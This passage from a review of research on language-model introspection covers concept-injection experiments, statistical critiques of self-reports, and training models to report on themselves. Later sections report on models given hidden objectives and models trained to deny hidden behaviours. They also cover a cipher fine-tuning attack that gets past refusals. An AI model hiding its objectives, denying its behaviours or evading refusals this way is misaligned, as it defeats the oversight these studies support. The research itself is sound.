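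Lindsey then injected "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. Injecting a random word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefill. The conversation's text was identical in all these cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its activations before the word appeared as well as on the text.

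This experiment comes closer to a natural use of introspection, because a model that can recognise words it didn't choose may be harder to manipulate with prefills. But the injection also led the model to claim someone else's word as its own and make up a reason why the word had come to mind. A report can therefore depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about how that state arose.

This effect was strongest when concepts were injected at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, and injections at the layer that worked best in the main experiment did not produce it. Opus 4.1 therefore probably has several narrow mechanisms for different introspective tasks rather than a single general one.

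### Controlling activations on request

Lindsey also asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The measure was the cosine similarity between the activations h and the concept vector v:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. On average, it was higher when Lindsey told the model to think about aquariums than when the model was told not to. Even when told not to, most models had a higher similarity for aquariums than for unrelated words, much as people find it hard not to think of something on command. Promising a reward for thinking about the word raised the similarity about as much as a direct instruction did.

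In Opus 4.1, the concept faded by the final layer, where it could have influenced the next word, but it was still present there in older models. The result shows that models can control their activations, but Lindsey cautions that this control may not require introspective awareness. An instruction to think about aquariums contains the word "aquariums", and the model may just carry it forward. Aoki and colleagues found much weaker control when models had to raise a score without being told what it measured.

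Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that the model can both report and change on request. It describes other representations as less reportable. If that is right, a model's success at reporting single words may be weak evidence that it can report the rest of its processing.

### What a report is worth

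Suppose that a model reports an injected thought, and its user doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with it. The probability of an injection depends on three numbers: the share p of conversations that contain one, the rate d of reports after an injection, and the rate f of false alarms:

P(injection, given a report) = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

For Opus 4.1, d is about 0.20. The false-alarm rate is harder to pin down, because 100 trials without a false alarm don't prove that it is zero. If it were 3 per cent, the chance of 100 clean trials in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. We can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that f is no higher than roughly 3 per cent. Using that limit gives the lowest probability of an injection that the data guarantee:

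| Share of conversations with an injection | Probability of an injection after a report | Probability of an injection without a report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | At least 87% | About 44% |
| 10% | At least 43% | About 8% |
| 1% | At least 6% | About 0.8% |

Half of the trials in Lindsey's experiment contained an injection. A report of an injected concept was strong evidence of an injection, but the absence of a report lowered the probability of one only from 50 to 44 per cent.

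In ordinary use, tampering would presumably be rare. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations contained an injection, the model would correctly report 20 of them and could raise as many as 297 false alarms. Its true false-alarm rate may be much lower, which would make its reports much more reliable. But to show that a report is at least 90 per cent likely to be correct when 1 per cent of conversations contain an injection, researchers would need more than 13,000 control trials without a false alarm.

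The 20 per cent figure counts only replies that name the right concept, but a user wouldn't know which concept was right. Also counting replies that name the wrong concept would increase d, so the figures for after a report would still be minimums.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran more control trials and found three false alarms in 972, which puts the upper limit on Gemma's false-alarm rate at about 0.8 per cent. If Gemma detects 35 per cent of injections (d = 0.35) and only 1 per cent of conversations contain one, a reported injection would have at least a 30 per cent chance of being real.

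However, that limit applies only to one wording of the prompt. With another wording, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93 per cent of pictures of objects, even though nothing had been injected. When shown a picture of a dog, for example, it reported the thought "loyalty".

The labels used for the answer options can greatly change how often a model reports an injection that did not happen. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens or nowhere, and asked three small open models to choose the label or "none". The models picked the right token 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. Llama-3.1-8B falsely reported an injection on 3 per cent of trials without one when the labels were the letters A to J in order, and on 87 per cent when they were the digits 0 to 9 in random order.

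Making a model more willing to report doesn't solve the problem. With its refusal direction removed, Gemma detected 63.8 per cent of injections but also reported one in 7.3 per cent of cases where there was none. If 1 per cent of conversations contained an injection, only about 8 per cent of its reports would be right.

### Detecting an injection after it has ended

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed the method so that a model couldn't get clues from its own reply. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, during a first exchange whose text was fixed in advance. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The concept remained only in the stored results of the model's earlier computation, which the model can access through self-attention when it processes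 later tokens.

They also started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". In a blog post credited to vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, the same team explains that measuring the probability reveals shifts of a fraction of a percentage point, which would otherwise take thousands of sampled answers to detect.

With an accurate description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" barely changed. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper:

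| Prompt | P("yes") without injection | P("yes") with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Description and document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

If 1 per cent of conversations contained an injection, the formula above would put the chance of an injection after a "yes" at about 33 per cent with the document and about 1.5 per cent without it.

Filler text of the same length had a much smaller effect, so the document's content mattered. But the explanation of the experiment didn't have to be accurate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got better results by asking vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient. That question is also easier, since the model could answer it by detecting the concept without recognising that anyone had inserted it.

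Across 16 of the prompts, injections raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for random noise of the same size. Injections hardly affected the model's answers to clear-cut questions, such as whether 2 + 2 equals 4, but changed its answers to confusing ones by up to 25.8 points. Part of the effect may therefore be a general push towards "yes" when the model is unsure.

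The model could not name the concepts freely, but it did better than chance at choosing them from a shuffled list of nine. The document raised the information in the model's choices from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify every concept perfectly. Performance varied widely between concepts. The model gave "programming" a probability of 99.7 per cent when that was the right answer, but it also favoured "programming" for many other concepts, and it almost never identified "bread".

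### Signals that fade in the last layers

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens to track how the answer developed inside the network. This method applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the computation had ended there. They injected the concepts at layers 21 to 42. Signs of detection appeared around layer 48, peaked at about layers 60 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two layers.

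A model can therefore carry information about an injection and still deny that one occurred. vgel and colleagues suggest that Lindsey's 20 per cent may underestimate what Claude represents internally. That seems plausible, but reading a signal that the last layers suppress takes an outside tool such as the logit lens, and a user who sees only the answer can't use that signal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not know why the signal fades. Post-training may teach models to deny having internal states, which would fit the effect of removing Gemma's refusal direction, or claims to have such states may just be rare in the text models learn from.

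The prompt document that helped this model did not help every model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document raised the false alarm rate to 97 per cent, and accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6 per cent accuracy with the document, but other documents worked about as well. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy".

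Developers would particularly like models to notice harmful changes in themselves. In a preliminary test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector for the difference between the ordinary Qwen model and a version that training had made broadly misaligned. On average, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" by only 2.0 percentage points when they asked about an injection, but by 16.6 points on questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

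## Competing explanations of the inserted-concept results

If a model reports injected thoughts only after injections, the injections must be causing the reports, but they could do so in several ways. The injected vector might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Or the model might detect that something is odd without being able to identify it or tell whether it arose inside the network or in the text. Nearly all the tests of these explanations use open models, because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations.

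### A push towards "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They told it that they might inject a thought at a sentence such as "The door opens slowly". They then added a concept vector to that sentence's tokens and asked whether the model had detected anything. Instead of counting answers, they measured how strongly the model leaned towards "yes":

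L = score for "yes" − score for "no"

L is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", before it turns these scores into probabilities, so e^L gives the odds of "yes" against "no". Without an injection, L was −3.96, so the odds were about 1 to 52. The strongest injection at the first layer raised L by 3.19 on average. If any rise in L counts as a detection, the model detected 97.3 per cent of these injections.

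Hahami and colleagues then made the same injections while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and L rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average, so the injections changed L by nearly the same amount whatever the question was about. They also rarely changed the model's answer. Even after the strongest injection, L averaged about −0.77, which means "no" was still roughly twice as likely as "yes".

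A push towards "yes" can't help a model choose between numbered sentences, so the researchers also gave Llama two tasks that required such a choice. In one, Llama saw ten sentences and had to pick the one with the injected thought. The researchers moved the injection through all ten positions, so a bias towards a particular number could not raise the score. Llama was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In the other task, two sentences both contained an injection and Llama had to pick the stronger one. Its best accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

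Both abilities depended on injecting the concept early in the network. The 88 per cent result came from injecting at layer 2, and from layer 11 onwards Llama did no better than chance. Hahami and colleagues investigated why, using a version with five sentences. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads at layer 3 (the units that carry out self-attention) increased their attention most towards the injected sentence. Turning this into an answer took many more layers. When they used the logit lens to read the model's provisional answer, it was right 28 per cent of the time at layer 4 and 72 per cent at layer 20. A late injection leaves too few layers to produce the answer, and the disturbance also fades as the computation goes on.

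These results show that Llama can use information about a disturbance in its activations, which a push towards answering "yes" would not explain. But a vector added at layer 2 changes a sentence's representation before the model has processed it much, so the effect may resemble inserting a strange word into the sentence, which the model could find by ordinary reading. Hahami and colleagues themselves attribute the ability to general-purpose attention rather than a specialised introspection circuit.

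### The average of 14 models

*Introspection or entropy?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, extends the comparison to 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For each model, it calculates how much more an injection shifts the detection question than it shifts factual questions:

advantage = (rise in L on the detection question) − (rise in L on factual questions)

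The average was 0.013, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. On average, then, the detection question had no advantage.

However, the advantage varied widely between models. It was 4.14 for Qwen-1.7B and 3.27 for Llama-3B, but −2.79 for OLMo-7B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B. The narrow interval can't reflect this variation. Even if the other ten models had all scored zero, an interval that treated each model as one observation would extend about a point either side of the average. A different set of 14 models might therefore have produced a clearly positive or negative average, and this average is a poor guide to any particular model.

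The post offers a simpler explanation for the individual differences, which is that injections make a model less certain and so shrink L towards zero. Suppose that an injection halves L on every question. A factual question that starts at −2 rises to −1, while a detection question that starts at −8 rises to −4. The detection question rises by 3 more than the factual one, although the model has detected nothing. In the experiments, the questions that a model most firmly answered "no" before the injection did tend to shift furthest towards "yes".

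Reversing the questions helps to separate shrinkage from a push towards "yes". The correct answer to "Is the Earth round?" is "yes", so a push towards "yes" would strengthen it and shrinkage would weaken it. In several models, including Qwen-235B and Gemma-27B, injections weakened it. The reversed detection question, which asked whether the trial was a control, gave much messier results. Injections made Qwen-14B more likely to answer that nothing had been injected. Shrinkage seems to explain much of the effect of injections on yes-or-no answers, but not all of it.

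In another test from the post, the question names one concept, and the injected vector represents either that concept or a very different one. For example, the model is asked whether it detects a thought about oceans when the vector represents "oceans" or "masquerades". A model that could identify the injected concept should be more likely to answer "yes" when that concept matches the question. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference.

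According to the post, open models sometimes name the right concept because of leakage. After the model writes that it detects an injected thought about something, the injected vector is still active and makes its own concept a likely next word. Morris and Plunkett, whom Hahami and colleagues cite, call this kind of process causal bypassing, because the injection causes the report without depending on any awareness of the injection.

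### Turning the injection off before the answer

One of the researchers who worked with Pearson-Vogel on the Qwen experiments replied under the post that its experiments used a different set-up. In the post, the injection stayed on while the model produced its answer, which adds noise to the answer and makes leakage possible. In the Qwen experiments, the injection had ended before the model answered, yet the model still picked the right concept from a list more often than chance. The researcher considers this strong evidence of introspection on earlier activations.

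The reply is right that an active vector can't explain those choices. But the stored results of the model's earlier computation still carry traces of the concept, and these could make the concept's name more likely without the model recognising that anything had happened to it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raise this objection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The Qwen result narrows down how an injection could lead to a report, but does not establish that the model recognises the injection.

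### Lindsey's control and some stricter ones

Lindsey's control used unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and injections did not produce more "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?* objects that counting answers can miss a large shift. Suppose an injection raises L, the log-odds of "yes", by 6 on every question. If L starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from almost zero to about 2 per cent, and the experimenter sees no change. If L starts at −3, the probability rises from about 5 to 95 per cent. If the detection question starts nearer zero than the control questions, the same shift would make the model seem to detect injections when it can't.

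The objection is sound, but it matters only if such shifts occur in the model under test. Lederman and Mahowald checked two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 20 such questions and 15,000 injection trials per model. Of the questions each model answered "no" to without an injection, all but one stayed below 3 per cent "yes" with injections. The logit lens showed that, in the intermediate layers, injections mostly lowered the odds of "yes" on these questions. On the detection question, injections raised those odds in the middle layers, often to between 10 and 1,000 times the odds in control trials, even when the model went on to answer "no". This is good evidence against a universal push towards "yes" in large models.

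Some of the data do fit the idea that injections reduce certainty. Without an injection, Qwen wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether it could remember previous conversations and whether a household fire could destroy a diamond. With injections, it said "yes" to each only slightly more than half the time.

Lederman and Mahowald then tried questions worded much more like the original experiment. They told Qwen that on half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it could feel them. At one combination of injection layer and strength, it said it could in 29 per cent of its coherent replies. They also asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, and with the same injections Qwen said "yes" 16.3 per cent of the time. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

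So part of the apparent detection rate comes from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions of this form. Qwen still reported injected thoughts more often, in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies, averaged over several injection strengths at the same layer.

In the hardest control, the injected model read a transcript of an experiment on a different model and had to say whether that model had been injected, with no evidence either way. For injections at many layers, it said "yes" about as often as it did about itself, so its self-reports for those layers can't count as introspection.

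When a concept was inserted at the early layers, the model said "yes" much more often about itself than about another model. Lederman and Mahowald originally took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, it also said "yes" less often, and they withdrew the claim. When they used a short prompt about another model, a gap often remained, but they no longer trust it much because small changes in the prompt affect the answers so much.

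### Why models say "apple"

A model could detect a disturbance without identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by studying wrong guesses. If a model partly identifies the concept, its wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "lake" for "ocean". If it detects only a disturbance, it should guess words that it tends to produce anyway.

They injected 821 concepts into each model. Qwen reported detecting a thought in 3.6 to 53.9 per cent of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. Llama's highest rates were 31.7 per cent for detection and 12.9 per cent for naming the concept. Neither model raised a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

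When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time and "dog", the next most common guess, 6.0 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and pleasant than the inserted concepts.

Qwen's "apple" answers under injection partly reflect its default word choice. With no injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when asked to name a word, but only 2.4 per cent when asked for a random word. Llama almost never says "apple" in response to requests like these, so there is no good explanation yet for why it tends to say "apple" under injection.

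Wrong guesses reveal little about how a model arrives at the right ones. Lederman and Mahowald therefore looked for ways to change naming without changing detection, and found several:

- **Supplying the word.** They replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept that they were about to inject, such as "Bread". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent. The largest rise in its detection rate at any layer was 11.4 points. The word alone caused no false alarms.
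- **Stopping the injection early.** When the injection ended before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before. If the injection had been in the later half of the network, however, it mentioned the concept much less.
- **Timing the guesses.** Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Right guesses came later, after about 43 words for injections at one of the layers they studied. Whether it had detected anything was often clear from its first word.

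Detection and naming therefore seem to be separate processes in these models. Much of the correct naming probably happens because the active vector gradually steers the reply towards the concept it represents. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a person notices a real effect and makes up the rest.

The name "content-agnostic" may be slightly too strong for this hypothesis. For injections in the earlier layers, stopping the vector before the reply did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so leakage during the reply can't fully explain those mentions. Some information about the concept survives, as it did in Pearson-Vogel's experiments, though nobody has shown that the model recognises where it comes from.

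The Claude results might need a different explanation, since Lindsey's main experiment counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the right concept. But his injections also continued while the model replied, so leakage could have supplied the name there too. He takes no position on whether naming and detection share a mechanism.

### Strange thoughts or strange prompts

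Even if models do sense an anomaly, they may be unable to detect that someone caused it. Singh and colleagues point out that in the original experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model could therefore get a perfect score by reporting only that its state is unusual.

To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the text was strange but they left the activations unchanged. In the prompt, just before describing the experiment, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and related everything to it. They call this the gaslight condition.

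Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B seemed to introspect well when they had only two answers to choose from, an injected thought or nothing. They detected a fair share of real injections and raised very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also classified gaslight trials, where the manipulation was in the prompt text, as injections. That could be reasonable when neither answer mentions a strange prompt, so the researchers added a third answer for this kind of manipulation. Llama then scored near chance and chose the injection answer disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had also done fairly well with two answers, failed with three.

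The wording of the prompt also affected these results, and some models failed even the easier two-way test with some prompts. But no model passed both the two-way and three-way tests with the same wording.

This counts strongly against the idea that these models know when someone has altered their activations, but it is weaker evidence about introspection in general. An instruction to be obsessed with sushi also changes a model's activations, and a system could monitor its own thoughts accurately without knowing where they came from, just as a person can notice a tune in their head without remembering hearing it. Singh and colleagues accept this, and think developers could probably train models to tell the two cases apart. They also say that passing their test wouldn't prove that a model represents its own states.

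Opus 4.1 has passed an easier test of this kind, in which it distinguished a concept Lindsey had injected from the sentence it was reading. Nobody has published a gaslight test of Opus 4.1.

### A circuit that suppresses "no"

Behavioural tests can only narrow down what happens between an injection and a report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked inside Gemma-3-27B, which did best on the task among the open models of similar size they tried. To study naming separately from detection, they prefilled the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept.

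They traced detection to two groups of features. In the layers soon after the injection, features that they call evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger. Different carriers respond to different directions of change in the activations, so together they cover many concepts. In later layers, "gate" features make the model more likely to deny that it has detected a thought. Without an injection, the gates stay active and the model answers "no", but when the injection is strong enough, the evidence carriers suppress the gates and the model can answer "yes".

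This helps to decide between the explanations, at least for Gemma. Macar and colleagues found that the simplest version of the push towards "yes", in which some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours that answer, could not explain detection. An intermediate circuit in the model turns many different disturbances into one kind of answer. The base model lacks this circuit and can't distinguish injections from ordinary trials.

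The circuit also supports Lederman and Mahowald's explanation. Because the carriers converge on the same default "no", the model can stop denying an injection without identifying the injected concept. It names the concept mostly in later layers.

It is less clear whether the circuit monitors the model's own processing or responds to anything unusual. Macar and colleagues describe an anomaly detector, which is what Singh and colleagues suspected. Researchers could test this directly by running the gaslight prompts through Gemma and checking whether they suppress the same gates. Singh and colleagues treat the circuit work as a first step towards the evidence they want, which is an internal monitoring process that researchers can separate from the process it monitors.

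### The J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic gave the name J-space to the small set of word-linked patterns that Claude can report and control better than its other representations.

The J-space suggests that Claude has some access to content, beyond what tests on open models have found. A tendency to say "yes" or a general sense that something was wrong would not explain why one set of representations is more reportable than another. The J-space could also help explain why injection experiments give such inconsistent results, since an injected vector might fall mostly inside or mostly outside that set.

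However, a pattern tied to the word "ocean" may be easy to report partly because it makes the model more likely to write "ocean", which is the leakage problem again. Researchers would have to rule out this explanation to show that Claude recognises such a pattern as its own thought. A model can also use a representation easily in many kinds of task without representing anything about itself.

### What carries over to Claude

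Results conflict even for the same open model. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reports no successes in 400 trials on a model in which Lederman and Mahowald found detection rates of up to 31.7 per cent. Injection strength may explain some of the conflict, since Lederman and Mahowald got those rates with strong injections and much lower rates with weaker ones. Their percentages also exclude garbled replies, which were very common with strong injections in Llama's later layers.

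In his December 2026 replications across many models, Shiller tested how much the rival explanations could account for. He also examined models' denials of having mental states, which may come from what they have learned about being an AI and can hide a correct answer. He concludes that complicating factors can produce much of the appearance of introspection and generally undermine the case for it, although a definite answer is not yet possible.

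Strictly speaking, most of the negative findings apply only to the open models tested. These include the matching shifts on detection and factual questions, the failure to distinguish "oceans" from "masquerades", the guesses of "apple", and the confusion between strange prompts and injections. The circuit was also found in an open model. All of these findings show what could produce a report like Claude's, without establishing what actually produced it.

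The published evidence on Claude itself comes from Anthropic. Lindsey's control makes a strong push towards "yes" unlikely in Opus 4.1, but because it counts answers, it can't exclude a smaller shift that matters only when the model is close to undecided. The J-space finding is also about Claude, but neither result rules out leakage or a general sensitivity to anomalies.

Singh and colleagues point out that Llama-3.1-70B failed their three-way test, even though it would count as substantially better than Claude by the standard of the two-way test. This is their reply to the argument that Claude is simply better at introspection than the models that failed. Their comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because they asked Llama only to detect an injection, while Opus 4.1's 20 per cent counts only trials in which it also named the concept. Still, a model can do well on detection alone without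 being able to say what kind of interference it has detected.

Shiller thinks the burden of proof now lies with researchers who have access to the closed models, since ordinary explanations account for similar behaviour in open ones. That seems fair, and the experiments would not be hard to design. A commenter on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* suggested that the decisive test would be to ask Claude about one concept while injecting another, and added that only someone at Anthropic could run it.

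## Training models to report on themselves

The experiments on inserted concepts mostly tested whatever ability a model already had. Researchers can also try to train that ability, usually in three steps:

1. Establish a fact about the model without asking it. They might add a concept to its activations, measure how its answer changes when they edit the prompt, or fine-tune it to behave in a known way.
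2. Ask the model about that fact and train it to give the matching answer.
3. Test it on kinds of fact that the training did not include.

Rewarding a model for calibrated confidence follows the same steps, and the fact it reports on is whether its answer is correct. The last step matters most because a model can learn the right replies to its training questions without learning anything general about itself.

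### Detecting inserted concepts

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to detect concept injection, using vectors for 500 concepts at six strengths. In about half of the training examples about injection, the model had to report the injected concept. In the others, the prompt suggested the wrong concept, the vector was random noise, or there was no injection.

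They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections, up from 7.9 per cent, and named the concept in 71.2 per cent of trials. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3 per cent. No model raised a false alarm in the main test, but in a smaller one, Gemma 2 9B detected 84 per cent of injections with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. At those rates, if 1 per cent of conversations contained an injection, only about 15 per cent of reported injections would be real.

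The new concepts came from the same method as the training concepts, which subtracts average activations. Rivera and Africa also computed vectors in other ways and gave them all the same length. Gemma's detection rate depended on how closely the new vectors pointed in the same direction as the old ones:

| How the vector was made | Cosine similarity to training method | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
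| Boundary of a classifier (SVM) | 0.80 | 89% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Gemma had therefore learned to detect a family of directions, and it would miss tampering that used other directions. Its detection was this narrow partly because training had taught the models to ignore random noise.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites these results as evidence that models have more introspective ability than they normally show. Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. There is some evidence for each view. Even before training, Gemma's later layers transformed injected vectors in a similarly predictable way, and fine-tuning seems to have linked the result to a verbal report. But the failures on other directions show that this link is narrow.

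Detecting an injection also didn't help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favoured a wrong answer to a factual question, the trained Gemma gave that answer 39.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent for the original. After training, Gemma's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. Even without an injection, the trained Qwen 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests, up from 1 per cent before training. Training a model this way to make it safer could therefore make it easier to misuse, even if it learns to report tampering.

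In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested whether training on one task improved performance on another. They trained Llama-1B to pick which of ten sentences contained an injection, which raised its average accuracy from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent. They then asked it which of two sentences contained the stronger injection, a task where guessing would score 50 per cent. The best of their training methods on this second task raised accuracy from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, which they describe as generalisation. The trained model reached 100 per cent at some combinations of layer and strength, so it must have done worse than chance at others. Training may have taught it something useful about strength, but not a dependable way to compare two injections.

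### Explaining one's own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, they gave Qwen a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether and how the answer changed. In another, they ran Qwen on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They trained a copy of Qwen and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict what would happen. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly right:

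| Model predicting the effect on Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

They interpret the copy's advantage as privileged access, but results on a third task suggest that similarity between the models may explain much of it. The task was to describe what a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B represents. The trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, while Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first fitted a translation between the two models' activations. Another model can apparently do about as well as the model itself if its activations have nearly the same format. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that models reported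 their own grammatical preferences no better than those of very similar models.

In a 2026 study of odd behaviour in response to real prompts, Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned about itself and the other. Training substantially improved the predictions, even on prompts from a new source, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

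The results may conflict because the tasks differ. Qwen's answer without the hint is a single letter, which a copy of Qwen could compute internally before it replies. Binder and colleagues' models likewise had an advantage in predicting one character of a response, but not in predicting the properties of a long response.

### Confessions and hidden objectives

A model may also deny a fault that it has detected in its own behaviour. To address this, OpenAI trains models to write a confession, a separate report on the main answer. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting to a broken instruction doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. A judge still has to decide whether the confession is honest, and training can't directly reward a model for admitting a fault that the judge can't recognise.

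In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on a much simpler kind of admission. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two examples from each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In each example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. None of the 770 examples mentioned secret goals.

They tested the model as an agent with a hidden objective in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors, choosing only American Airlines even though those flights cost far more, and keep that restriction confidential. When asked directly, ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely reported a hidden objective in at most 1 per cent of cases. Under further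 questioning, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

This is a large gain in honesty, but it didn't require introspection, because the objective was in the prompt. The trained model could even report the objectives in transcripts that ordinary GPT-4.1 had produced, though less fully than it reported its own. It also tended to describe its instructions whether or not it had carried them out.

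Further experiments show why the training carried over. A model trained to admit wrong answers, but not to produce them, revealed no details of its hidden objectives. The researchers also trained the model on hard questions that it consistently got wrong. Teaching it to make admissions that matched the correct answers had little effect on its honesty about hidden objectives, but teaching it to make admissions that matched its own beliefs had a much larger effect. The training therefore seems to have strengthened a link between what the model represents as true and what it says.

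Some of the gain may come from an unwanted side effect of the training, which made the model less likely to follow its system prompt. When a user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, the trained model followed the system prompt 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent. A model that is less likely to follow its system prompt will also be worse at keeping the secrets in it. The researchers think this probably contributed to the gain but wasn't the main cause.

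### Behaviour stored in the weights

If training has stored a tendency in a model's weights, nobody can find it by reading the prompt. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each version describe its own behaviour.

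They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained to deny them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool and 44 per cent for the best tool that reads a model's internals. The researchers also trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, imitating an attack that a customer could make through a company's fine-tuning service. For seven of the nine, the adapter reported at least once that the model failed to refuse harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher.

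Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out an ability the models already have. Their best evidence is that a minimal adapter on one layer of a smaller model achieved 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance. An adapter that small has little room to store a new method of self-examination.

However, the adapter often makes models report behaviours they do not have. A model with none of the behaviours from the adapter's training still tends to claim some of them. Expectations learned in training also affect the reports. When the researchers added harmless role-play to the training examples, the average reporting rate for one group of harmful behaviours in AuditBench fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. The researchers do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense, since they did not test for privileged access.

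Developers also need to find changes that nobody intended. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned models made for many purposes. They measured whether each was more or less likely to answer harmful requests than the model it came from. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, become riskier or stayed the same.

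Their hardest test used new models and new categories of harm:

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common training label | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Best adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

For Gemma, the adapter was less than one point better than giving the same label every time. The probe did slightly better than the adapter on average when the models were familiar and only the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores alone show no clear practical advantage over a probe, but an adapter can also describe the change in words.

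### Activation oracles as a check

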